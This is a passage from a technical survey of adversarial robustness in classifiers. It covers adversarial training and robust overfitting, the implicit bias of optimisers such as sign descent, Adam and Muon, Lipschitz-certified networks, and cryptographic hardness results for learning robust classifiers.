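at the point $(1,0)$, where the output is 1. The second neuron is below its threshold, so the gradient contains no trace of it. An attack of radius 0.5 that starts at this point only ever changes $x_1$ and lowers the output to 0.5. But raising $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.2 flips the label. Starting from a random point in the ball helps, because the second neuron is active in part of it.

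Thresholds like this make network A robust, so an invisible neuron is not necessarily a defect. An attack has to test whether the neuron becomes active anywhere within the ball, and a few dozen gradient steps may not be enough to do this in a network with thousands of neurons and many layers.

The theorem of Gao and colleagues holds for any attack, but it guarantees a low loss only under the attack used in training. If that attack was weak, a stronger one may still succeed. Many other defences failed against stronger attacks because they made the gradient uninformative without making the network robust. Gao and colleagues cite a 2018 evaluation in which adversarial training with projected gradient steps was the only defence that still worked under carefully designed attacks.

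### Robust training examples, fragile new ones

Even when adversarial training solves the inner problem exactly, it ensures robustness only on the training set, and robustness can take much more data than accuracy to generalize to new examples.

A model with two clusters shows why. Let the centres be $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with $\|\mu\|=\sqrt d$, and let the noise have standard deviation $\nu$ in each coordinate. A simple way to learn a linear classifier is to average the vectors $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples. The result is $\mu$ plus leftover noise of length about $\nu\sqrt{d/n}$, and the typical distance from a new example to the decision boundary is

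$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1+\nu^2/n}}.$$

In 10,000 dimensions with $\nu=4$, a classifier trained on one example mislabels only about one in a billion new examples. But its typical robust radius is only 24, compared with 100 for the classifier that knows $\mu$. The radius rises to 71 with 16 training examples and to 93 with 100 examples. The noise left in the learned classifier is nearly perpendicular to new examples, so it rarely causes mistakes, but an attacker can perturb an example in the direction of that noise.

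In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and co-workers proved that no algorithm can avoid needing extra examples for robustness in a similar model, with perturbations limited in each coordinate. One example can be enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly like $\sqrt d$.

Robust fitting also requires more capacity. Gao and colleagues proved that any family of models able to robustly fit every possible labelling of $n$ examples has a VC dimension of at least order $nd$. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Ordinary fitting is possible with a VC dimension of about $n$, up to a logarithmic factor. A family large enough for robust fitting can also fit a great deal of noise.

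In practice this appears as *robust overfitting*, which Leslie Rice and co-workers described in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while it keeps rising on training images. Stopping training early avoids the decline but doesn't remove its cause.

### Examples a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to particular training examples. They trained 60 networks of each of four designs on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 networks of the small MobileNet-V2 design failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images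 are not simply mislabelled or corrupted. This gives some support to the view that network size matters, though by affecting what training can fit robustly and not only what a network can represent.

To explain how these images do harm, Lee and Chung analysed a simplified model, in which the network has two layers and a cubic activation function. Each input consists of several patches, one containing the signal and the others random noise. In most examples the signal is a feature $u$, but in a few it is a different feature $v$, which the network cannot detect because its weights must stay perpendicular to $v$.

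If all the training examples carry $u$, the network learns $u$ during adversarial training, and the robust error on new examples tends to zero. If a few examples carry $v$ instead, the network still learns $u$ first, and the loss and gradients on the ordinary examples become small. The loss on the examples with $v$ stays high, and the network can reduce it only by memorising their noise patches. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to a new example and overpower the signal $u$. Lee and Chung proved that the robust error then approaches at least one half, even if the number of examples with $v$ is only of order $\ln d$.

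This result is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the perturbations used in training can change only the signal patch, while the attacker at test time can change every patch. The network is therefore never trained against perturbations of the noise patches. Lee and Chung argue that failure in such an idealised setting comes from the unlearnable examples themselves, but training against perturbations of all patches might make the memorised noise less useful to an attacker.

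Their experiment on real images does not have this limitation. They replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew as they replaced more images.

### Why a robust teacher can make a poor student

The same mechanism explains a surprising result in *adversarial distillation*, a variant of adversarial training in which a small network (the student) learns from the output probabilities of a robust network (the teacher) instead of from fixed labels. A more robust teacher often does not produce a more robust student.

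With two classes, let $p$ be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label. If the student's score on the perturbed example is $s$, its loss is

$$p\,\ell(s)+(1-p)\,\ell(-s).$$

For a confident teacher, $p$ is close to 1 and the loss is almost the same as in ordinary adversarial training. Training keeps pushing the student's score up, even on examples whose features the student cannot represent, so the student ends up memorising noise. If the teacher is undecided, $p=1/2$ and the loss is lowest at $s=0$, so training does not push the student to memorise anything. Lee and Chung proved that, in their model, students of the undecided teacher reach a robust error close to zero, while students of the confident one overfit as in ordinary adversarial training. Both teachers can be robust themselves, but the confident one uses a feature that the student cannot represent.

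They then compared two publicly available teachers on CIFAR-10. One teacher's predictions on the unlearnable images were nearly certain, with an average entropy of 0.059, while the other's were very uncertain, with an average of 1.882. A uniform guess among ten classes has an entropy of 2.30. The table gives averages over five distillation methods. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

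| | Confident teacher | Undecided teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy on unperturbed test images | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall in robust test accuracy from its peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |

Two teachers can differ in many ways besides their confidence on these images. But Lee and Chung also looked at a larger collection of public models, and found that students did better when the teacher had higher entropy on the unlearnable images and worse when the teacher was more robust.

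## Margin-based methods and the choice of optimiser

Adversarial training increases the input-space margin indirectly, by fitting perturbed examples. Other methods try to increase it directly. Some change the optimiser so that its implicit bias suits the expected attack. Others include the distance to the decision boundary in the loss, or limit how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

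### Which margin an optimiser maximises

So far we have measured perturbations by their Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length. An attacker may instead face a limit on the largest change to any single coordinate (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or on the sum of the absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm). The most robust linear classifier depends on which limit applies.

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of a linear classifier $w\cdot x$ by $w\cdot\delta$. The most that a perturbation of size 1 can achieve is the *dual norm* of $w$, written $\|w\|_*$:

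- Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attacker changes every coordinate by the full amount, so the dual norm is $\sum_i|w_i|$, the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$.
- Under an $\ell_1$ limit, the attacker spends everything on the coordinate with the largest weight, so the dual norm is $\max_i|w_i|$, the $\ell_\infty$ norm.
- Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best perturbation is parallel to $w$, and the dual norm is the ordinary length.

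The distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_*$, so the most robust classifier that gives every training example a score of at least 1 is the one with the smallest dual norm $\|w\|_*$.

Optimisers differ in the norm they keep small. *Steepest descent* takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size in some norm. With the $\ell_2$ norm this is gradient descent. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount. With the $\ell_1$ norm it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In 2018, Suriya Gunasekar and co-workers proved that when these methods train a linear classifier with the exponential loss on separable data, each converges in direction to the classifier that is smallest in the method's norm among those with a margin of at least 1 on every training example.

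Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined these two facts in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* to show that gradient descent finds the linear classifier most robust to $\ell_2$ attacks, coordinate descent the one most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and sign descent the one most robust to $\ell_1$ attacks. Coordinate descent is steepest descent in the $\ell_1$ norm and sign descent is steepest descent in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and each gives robustness in the other's norm because the two norms are dual.

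Two training points are enough to show this. Let $(2,1)$ have label $+1$ and $(-2,-1)$ have label $-1$. Both points have the score $2w_1+w_2$ for any $w$, so the loss always falls fastest along $(2,1)$. From $w=0$, gradient descent moves $w$ along $(2,1)$, sign descent along $(1,1)$ and coordinate descent along $(1,0)$. The table gives the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary for each $w$, after scaling $w$ to a score of 1.

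| Method | $w$ | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $(0.4,\,0.2)$ | **2.24** | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | $(0.5,\,0)$ | 2 | **2** | 2 |
| Sign descent | $(0.33,\,0.33)$ | 2.12 | 1.5 | **3** |

Faghri and colleagues found the same pairing in simulations with more dimensions than examples, and the gaps between the methods widened as the ratio of dimensions to examples grew. A very small explicit penalty on the right norm worked as well. Unlike adversarial training, neither approach requires the user to know the achievable radius in advance.

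The design of the model can also change the norm. Faghri and colleagues studied two-layer linear convolutional networks, which slide filters over the input and have no activation function. These networks compute the same functions $w\cdot x$ as a linear classifier, but gradient descent favours the $w$ whose Fourier coefficients (the sizes of the waves that add up to $w$) have the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. By duality, the result is as robust as a linear classifier can be to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are all within a given size.

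Suppose such a network has 1,024 inputs and resists all perturbations whose Fourier coefficients are at most 1. Changing one input by 32 gives every frequency a coefficient of 1, so the network resists that change. A regular wave across the whole input reaches the same coefficient with an amplitude of only 0.06. Faghri and colleagues used perturbations bounded in this way to attack adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and reduced accuracy almost to zero with changes that were still hard to see. Those networks had been trained against $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and their robustness did not carry over to a different norm.

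### Changing the optimiser of a nonlinear network

Matching the norms yields the best linear classifier, but on perpendicular clusters even that classifier has an $\ell_2$ radius that shrinks as clusters are added. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to deep homogeneous networks. Once a network fits the training set, steepest descent with infinitely small steps increases a margin defined with the algorithm's own norm on the weights, and any limit is a KKT point of the corresponding margin problem. This margin is still in parameter space, so changing the optimiser does not necessarily bring the network closer to a large margin in input space.

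The $d$ perpendicular inputs from the comparison of networks A and B illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a network has no biases, half its neurons have positive output weights, and no weight may exceed 1 in size, the constraint that suits sign descent. A positive neuron can then add at most $\sqrt d$ to the score of a positive example, and it reaches this maximum on every positive example only if it gives full weight to all of them at once. Networks that average therefore again have the largest margin, but their $\ell_2$ radius on the training set is at most 1, against 50 for network A in 10,000 dimensions. The averaging network withstands every $\ell_1$ perturbation of size up to $\sqrt d=100$, which is the best possible, so sign descent still helps with $\ell_1$ robustness here but not with $\ell_2$ robustness.

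On other data, sign descent can separate features that gradient descent merges. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks on three Gaussian clusters in the plane. In one simulation, the two positive clusters have centres at $(0.225,\pm0.3)$ and the negative one at $(-0.375,0)$. The paper proves, for a simplified linear loss, that gradient flow turns every neuron towards $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, which gives a straight boundary at $x_1=0$. Sign descent turns the positive neurons towards $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the boundary bends around the negative cluster. The smallest distance from a cluster centre to the boundary is 0.225 for gradient flow and 0.31 for sign descent. The largest possible is 0.335.

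Adam without its running averages is sign descent, and in simulations full Adam also learned a bent boundary. Vasudeva and colleagues then tested Adam on image and text datasets with misleading cues, such as a coloured patch that predicts the digit during training but not afterwards. Adam relied on these cues less than stochastic gradient descent did. These tests measure resistance to a change in the data, not resistance to an adversary.

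Adam's advantage also depends on the coordinates used for the data. Adam rescales each weight separately, so rotating the data changes the classifier it learns, whereas gradient descent learns the same classifier, rotated with the data. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that arbitrarily small changes to the training data can make Adam generalise much worse. A suitable change of coordinates lets Adam learn the bent boundary again.

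### A mismatch costs robust accuracy even in adversarial training

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that the choice of optimiser matters even in adversarial training, where the loss includes the right attack. They trained linear classifiers on the worst-case exponential loss at radius $r$, for data that some linear classifier can separate at that radius. Steepest descent with respect to a given norm then converges to the classifier with the smallest such norm among those that fit all perturbed training examples. Every optimiser reaches perfect robust accuracy on the training set, but the resulting classifiers differ on new examples.

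For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they bounded the robust error on new examples by $C/(2\sqrt n)$ plus a term that is the same for both methods, where $n$ is the number of training examples and

$$C_{\text{coordinate}}=\|w^*\|_1\big(\|x\|_\infty\sqrt{2\ln 2d}+r\big),\qquad C_{\text{gradient}}=\|w^*\|_2\big(\|x\|_2+r\sqrt d\big).$$

Here $w^*$ is a linear classifier that labels all perturbed inputs correctly, and each norm of $x$ is the maximum over the training set. The factor $\sqrt d$ comes from the mismatch between an $\ell_2$ optimiser and an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

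The best optimiser depends on the data as well as on the attack. Suppose there are 512 features, four of which determine the label, and each input has only four non-zero features, all of size 1. If $w^*$ has four weights of size 1, then $C_{\text{coordinate}}\approx14.9+4r$ and $C_{\text{gradient}}\approx4+45r$. Gradient descent has the better bound without perturbations, but coordinate descent has the better one once $r$ exceeds about 0.26. If instead all the features affect the label but each input has few non-zero ones, gradient descent has the better bound with or without perturbations.

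These are upper bounds, so they cannot prove that gradient descent does worse, but simulations found large differences. With dense inputs and a dense $w^*$, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well in standard training. In adversarial training on few examples, however, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent, although the bounds had predicted little difference. At the largest radius at which the data remain separable, all the methods find the same classifier.

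Changing how the weights are parameterised can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. Tsilivis and colleagues wrote each weight as $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ and ran gradient descent on $u$ and $v$. The smallest value of $u_i^2+v_i^2$ that produces a given $w_i$ is $|w_i|$, so keeping $u$ and $v$ small in the $\ell_2$ norm keeps $w$ small in the $\ell_1$ norm. In their simulations, gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ generalised much better under $\ell_\infty$ attacks than gradient descent on $w$.

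The results are harder to predict for nonlinear networks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 0.2 per pixel. Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent was 4.11 percentage points better on test digits and avoided robust overfitting. Gradient descent did better in convolutional networks. The rule for linear classifiers would pair sign descent with $\ell_1$ attacks, so it explains neither result.

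### Muon and Adam in adversarial training

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole, replacing its accumulated gradient with a matrix that has the same singular directions but all singular values equal to 1. With exact arithmetic, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a matrix. On linearly separable data, Muon maximises the margin in that norm, though *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) covers cases where it loses this bias towards the maximum spectral-norm margin.

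The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is also the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a perturbation, which makes Muon look promising for robustness. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proved that Muon with weight decay $\lambda$ keeps the spectral norm of every matrix below about $1/\lambda$, unless it started higher. At the value used in the paper, $\lambda=0.0005$, this limit is 2,000 per layer, or four million for two consecutive layers, which is too large to give a useful guarantee of robustness.

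The experiments are more informative. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 0.5, at the end of adversarial training against the same kind of perturbation. AdamW is a common variant of Adam, SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and the ViT networks are transformers.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 63.5% | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 62.3% | 61.2% | 68.6% |
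| WideResNet-34-20 | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| ViT-B | 53.0% | 20.5% | 42.6% |
| ViT-L | 54.4% | 14.8% | 46.7% |

Muon was best on the convolutional networks and SGD on the transformers. SGD also did best on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, although they did little tuning of Muon at that scale. Muon did not prevent robust overfitting. In one Muon run with WideResNet-34-20, the network's accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 11.1% at the end of training.

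Very long standard training can also seem to produce robustness. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reports on networks trained on handwritten digits for 20 million steps of SGD. Robust accuracy rose with the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss for several classes) but not with the squared loss. The rise coincided with numerical errors in the softmax, so it is doubtful evidence of implicit bias.

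### Certificates from the Lipschitz constant

No optimiser discussed so far bounds how fast a nonlinear network's scores can fall as the input moves. If such a bound is known, it can be combined with the scores to compute a radius within which the predicted class cannot change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of methods based on this idea.

Suppose a network computes one score per class, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$. Moving the input by a distance $s$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Ls$. The gap between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,Ls$, because one can fall while the other rises. The label therefore cannot change within the radius

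$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.8 and $L=1$, the certified radius is $1.2/\sqrt2\approx0.85$. If $L=4$, it is 0.21.

Without control over $L$, a large gap is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, but the gap fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with $L=1$ had a gap of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of 0.24.

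Fixing the Lipschitz constant $L$ restores the link between score and distance that exists in linear models. If a classifier has a single output $f$ and $L\le1$, every point $x$ is at least $|f(x)|$ away from the decision boundary. Conversely, if a classifier labels every training point correctly and its boundary is at least $D$ away from all of them, the signed distance to that boundary is a function with Lipschitz constant 1 whose score is at least $D$ at every training point. The highest minimum score that any function with $L\le1$ can reach on the training points therefore equals the largest input-space margin that any classifier can reach.

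Limiting the length of the weight vector has no such effect, as the comparison of networks A and B showed.

A certificate based on the global value of $L$ can still give a radius far below the true one. In 10,000 dimensions, network A has $L=2$ and a score of 1, so its certified radius is 0.5, while its true radius is 50. This gap arises because the network is steepest where all its neurons are active, and those inputs are at least 50 times as long as the training inputs. The averaging network has $L=1$, and its certified radius of 1 is exact. A method that maximises this certificate would therefore rank the averaging network above network A, and would rank the signed distance to the best boundary, which has a certified radius of 70.7, above both.

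### Training for a large margin

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) builds the certificate into the training loss. At each step, the method computes an upper bound on $L$ and, in effect, subtracts $\sqrt2\,Lr$ from the score of the correct class before evaluating the loss. The loss is then low only if the gap exceeds what a perturbation of length $r$ could remove. Unlike adversarial training, this method minimises an overestimate of the worst-case loss, so its guarantee does not depend on the strength of an attack.

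*MMA Training* instead measures the margin with an attack. For each example, it looks for the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, then lowers the loss at that boundary point, which pushes the boundary away from the example. Each example thus has its own radius, whereas adversarial training uses one radius for all, which may be too large for examples close to another class and too small for the rest. The method provides no certificates, because the attack may miss a shorter perturbation.

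The main weakness of Lipschitz-margin training is that $L$ is hard to bound tightly for an ordinary deep network. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is about a million for 20 layers of norm 2, even if the true constant is much smaller. Most later work therefore builds networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. The usual building blocks are orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and keep the bound tight.

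There are several ways to keep a weight matrix $W$ orthogonal during training. A penalty on $\|W^\top W-I\|^2$ makes it only approximately orthogonal. A formula such as $W=e^{\theta-\theta^\top}$ produces an orthogonal matrix from any square matrix $\theta$, which gradient descent can train without constraints. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the optimiser so that each step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. This takes little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

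The constraint alone does not produce large certificates. Brau and colleagues note that a network with $L=1$ may have correct certificates that are all close to zero if its loss does not reward large gaps.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for LipNeXt and two earlier designs with $L=1$, AOL from 2022 and BRONet from 2025.

| Network | Parameters | Unperturbed | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
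|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at radius 0.14. A version trained for larger perturbations certifies 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network. Both figures at radius 1 are far below the 67.0% that the diffusion-based method certifies in Emmanouilidis and colleagues' comparison.

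Many high certified accuracies come from *randomised smoothing*, which labels an image by majority vote over many noisy copies. Smoothing also works by limiting steepness. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a class wins a share $p$ of the votes, then $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, where $\Psi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This bound holds however steep the base classifier is, but each label requires many runs of the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

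More parameters improve robustness only with enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes, increasing LipNeXt's width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, the larger network was less robust at the two larger radii until Hu and colleagues added generated images. These results are consistent with the law of robustness, under which fitting data smoothly requires many parameters.

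According to Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any dataset size, there are tasks where a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one from that many examples. In these tasks the sign of one small coordinate always gives the label, but an attacker can easily change that sign, so a robust classifier has to use the larger coordinates.

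### What the constraint costs

A tight constraint on every layer can exclude functions that are not steep. The absolute value $|x|$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a two-layer ReLU network computes it as $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$. But each layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$, so scaling both down to 1 gives $|x|/2$, which halves the score and therefore the certified radius.

Other designs avoid this loss. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) replaces the ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the outputs of small groups of neurons. For example, a layer that outputs $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, followed by sorting and a layer of norm 1, gives exactly $|x|$. Adding a skip connection to a ReLU layer also avoids the loss, since $x-2\sigma(x)=-|x|$. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that, on a bounded region, ReLU networks with such connections and $L\le1$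 can approximate every single-output function with $L\le1$. For two classes, the constraint therefore does not, in principle, rule out the most robust classifier. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for networks with several outputs.

The constraint still excludes many useful building blocks. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only when its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign, so LipNeXt uses shifts instead of convolutions. The standard attention layer of transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant, and nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

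The measured accuracies also show a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unperturbed images. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42 among the networks trained without generated images, but it mislabels 28% of unperturbed images. On ImageNet, LipNeXt labels 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly when trained for radius 0.14, but only 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Requiring a larger gap on every example makes the difficult ones harder to fit.

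Certificates can also fail for numerical reasons. A common method for computing the spectral norm approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and inflates the radius. Even with a correct $L$, the proof relies on exact arithmetic, while real networks round the results of their calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this rounding produces counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. Someone who controls the weights can make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the ball.

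## Whether any efficient algorithm could find the robust classifier

Every method so far trains a network with some form of gradient descent. If no efficient algorithm can find the robust classifier, a better loss or optimiser will not help. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known learning methods are fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argued for the third. The view that gradient descent prefers fragile networks is a version of the fourth.

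### A task that defeats statistical queries

Mathematicians can rarely prove that no efficient algorithm exists for a problem, so Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved it for a restricted kind of algorithm. In the *statistical query model*, an algorithm never sees individual examples. It can only request the average, over all inputs and labels, of any function with values between 0 and 1, and it receives an answer within $\tau$ of the true average. About $T/\tau^2$ examples are enough to answer $T$ queries, so 1,000 queries with a precision of 0.01 correspond to about ten million examples. Gradient descent fits this model because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over the data.

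Their task hides the useful information from such averages. It starts from two distributions on the line that share their first few moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on) with the standard normal distribution, but whose values stay apart. A small case shows the idea:

- Distribution A takes the values $-1$ and $1$, each with probability $1/2$.
- Distribution B takes the value $0$ with probability $2/3$, and $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ with probability $1/6$ each.

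A and B both have mean 0, mean square 1 and mean cube 0, like the standard normal distribution, yet every value of A is at least $\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$ away from every value of B. They first differ in the fourth moment, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. Bubeck and colleagues matched many more moments and blurred the values slightly.

The next step is to choose some perpendicular directions in $d$-dimensional space and keep them secret. In one class, the coordinates along these directions follow A, and in the other they follow B. All other coordinates are Gaussian noise in both classes. With 100 hidden directions, two examples from opposite classes are at least $10\times0.73=7.3$ apart, so anyone who knows the directions can build a classifier with a robust radius of about 3.7. The last step adds a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can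 read the label from this coordinate, but a perturbation of length $\rho$ makes the coordinate useless.

With unlimited time, a learner can find a robust classifier from on the order of $d$ examples. It can test every candidate set of directions, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of $d$ to find a classifier that withstands perturbations even slightly longer than $\rho$. For almost every choice of hidden directions, the answer to a given query is nearly the same as for pure Gaussian noise, so each query rules out only a tiny share of the candidates.

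But the hidden classifier is not very robust. Its radius grows at most like $\sqrt{\ln d}$, which is about 3 in 10,000 dimensions, where the inputs have length 100. The model also excludes some algorithms, such as the nearest-neighbour rule. Bubeck and colleagues expect that rule to fail too, because an example's distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution, but they have not proved it.

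### Hiding the robust rule behind a secret key

Cryptography allows stronger results, but they rely on unproved assumptions. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses random strings of $n$ bits as one class and the outputs of a pseudorandom generator as the other. Such a generator expands a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. If the seed has 500 bits and the output has 1,000, there are at most $2^{500}$ outputs, and the chance that a random string lies within 100 bit flips of any of them is below one in two billion. A classifier that searches through all the outputs therefore tolerates 50 flipped bits in nearly every example.

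That search would take far too long, so they chose a generator with a secret key. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of a large number $N$ can quickly recognise its outputs. Doing so without the factors would contradict the *quadratic residuosity assumption*, which states that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo $N$ from certain non-squares. As before, an extra coordinate that contains the label makes the task easy for a learner that ignores robustness.

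Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, pointed out a gap. The key helps to recognise intact outputs, but not damaged ones. The classifier has to try every combination of flipped bits, which is feasible only if the attacker flips a constant number of them. Their own construction avoids this with an error-correcting code and a pseudorandom function $F_s$, whose values no efficient algorithm can predict without the secret key $s$. Each example comes about in three steps:

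1. Draw a random string $x$ and compute the bit $F_s(x)$. For the second class, flip this bit.
2. Encode $x$ and the bit together as a string of $m$ bits, with enough redundancy to recover them after an attacker flips up to $m/8$ bits.
3. Put the label in front as one extra bit.

A learner can classify unperturbed inputs by reading the first bit. Once an attacker erases that bit, the learner must predict $F_s$ at a string that was not in the training set, and no efficient algorithm can do this noticeably better than by guessing. Someone who knows $s$ can decode the string and check the bit. If we write the bits as $\pm1$, flipping the sign of a coordinate requires changing it by at least 1, so the classifier that uses $s$ withstands every perturbation with Euclidean norm less than $\sqrt{m/8}\approx0.35\sqrt m$. This bound is a fixed fraction of the input's norm, while a perturbation of norm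 1 reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing.

A variant uses the codewords of a random linear code as one class and the same codewords with every bit flipped as the other. Its hardness depends on the assumed hardness of *learning parity with noise* (LPN), the problem of telling slightly corrupted codewords from random strings, or of *learning with errors* (LWE), which replaces bits with integers modulo a large number. A learner can produce fresh examples of both classes but still cannot classify perturbed ones. However, the efficient robust classifier in the LPN version tolerates only about $\sqrt m$ flipped bits, a perturbation of order $m^{1/4}$, so it is fragile on the scale used here.

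| What the task shows | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robust classifier exists, but no efficient one does | Some function is hard to compute on average | Proved, since a random function is hard |
| A robust classifier with a key exists, but no efficient learner finds one (generator version) | Quadratic residuosity | No published efficient attack on ordinary computers; a large quantum computer would break it |
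| The same, with up to $m/8$ flipped bits | One-way functions exist | Unproved, but true if LWE is hard |
| The same, with learners that can also generate examples | LPN or LWE | LWE stands for unstructured lattices |

(A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, and pseudorandom functions can be built from any such function.)

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published new results on lattices, the regular grids of points behind LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that these include a much faster quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The result of Degwekar and colleagues is unaffected because it uses random matrices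 without the extra structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

### Where hardness cannot be the explanation

These theorems all concern new examples. On the training set, a robust network can be found efficiently as long as no two examples point in nearly the same direction. The weights of the network with one neuron per example come directly from the data, so constructing it takes about as long as reading the dataset. Computational hardness therefore cannot explain why gradient flow ends at a fragile network when the examples are nearly orthogonal.

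In the cluster model, new examples are just as easy to classify. A simple procedure computes the inner product of every pair of training examples, groups those whose inner product exceeds $d/2$, averages each group, and gives a new input the label of the nearest average. With 20 perpendicular clusters in 2,000 dimensions, noise level $\nu=0.1$, and 1,000 training examples, inner products are about 2,000 within a cluster and about 0 between clusters. They typically vary by about 6, so the grouping is practically certain to be right. The procedure takes about a billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The averages are about 0.6 from the true centres, which are 63 apart, so the resulting classifier is nearly as robust as the Bayes classifier.

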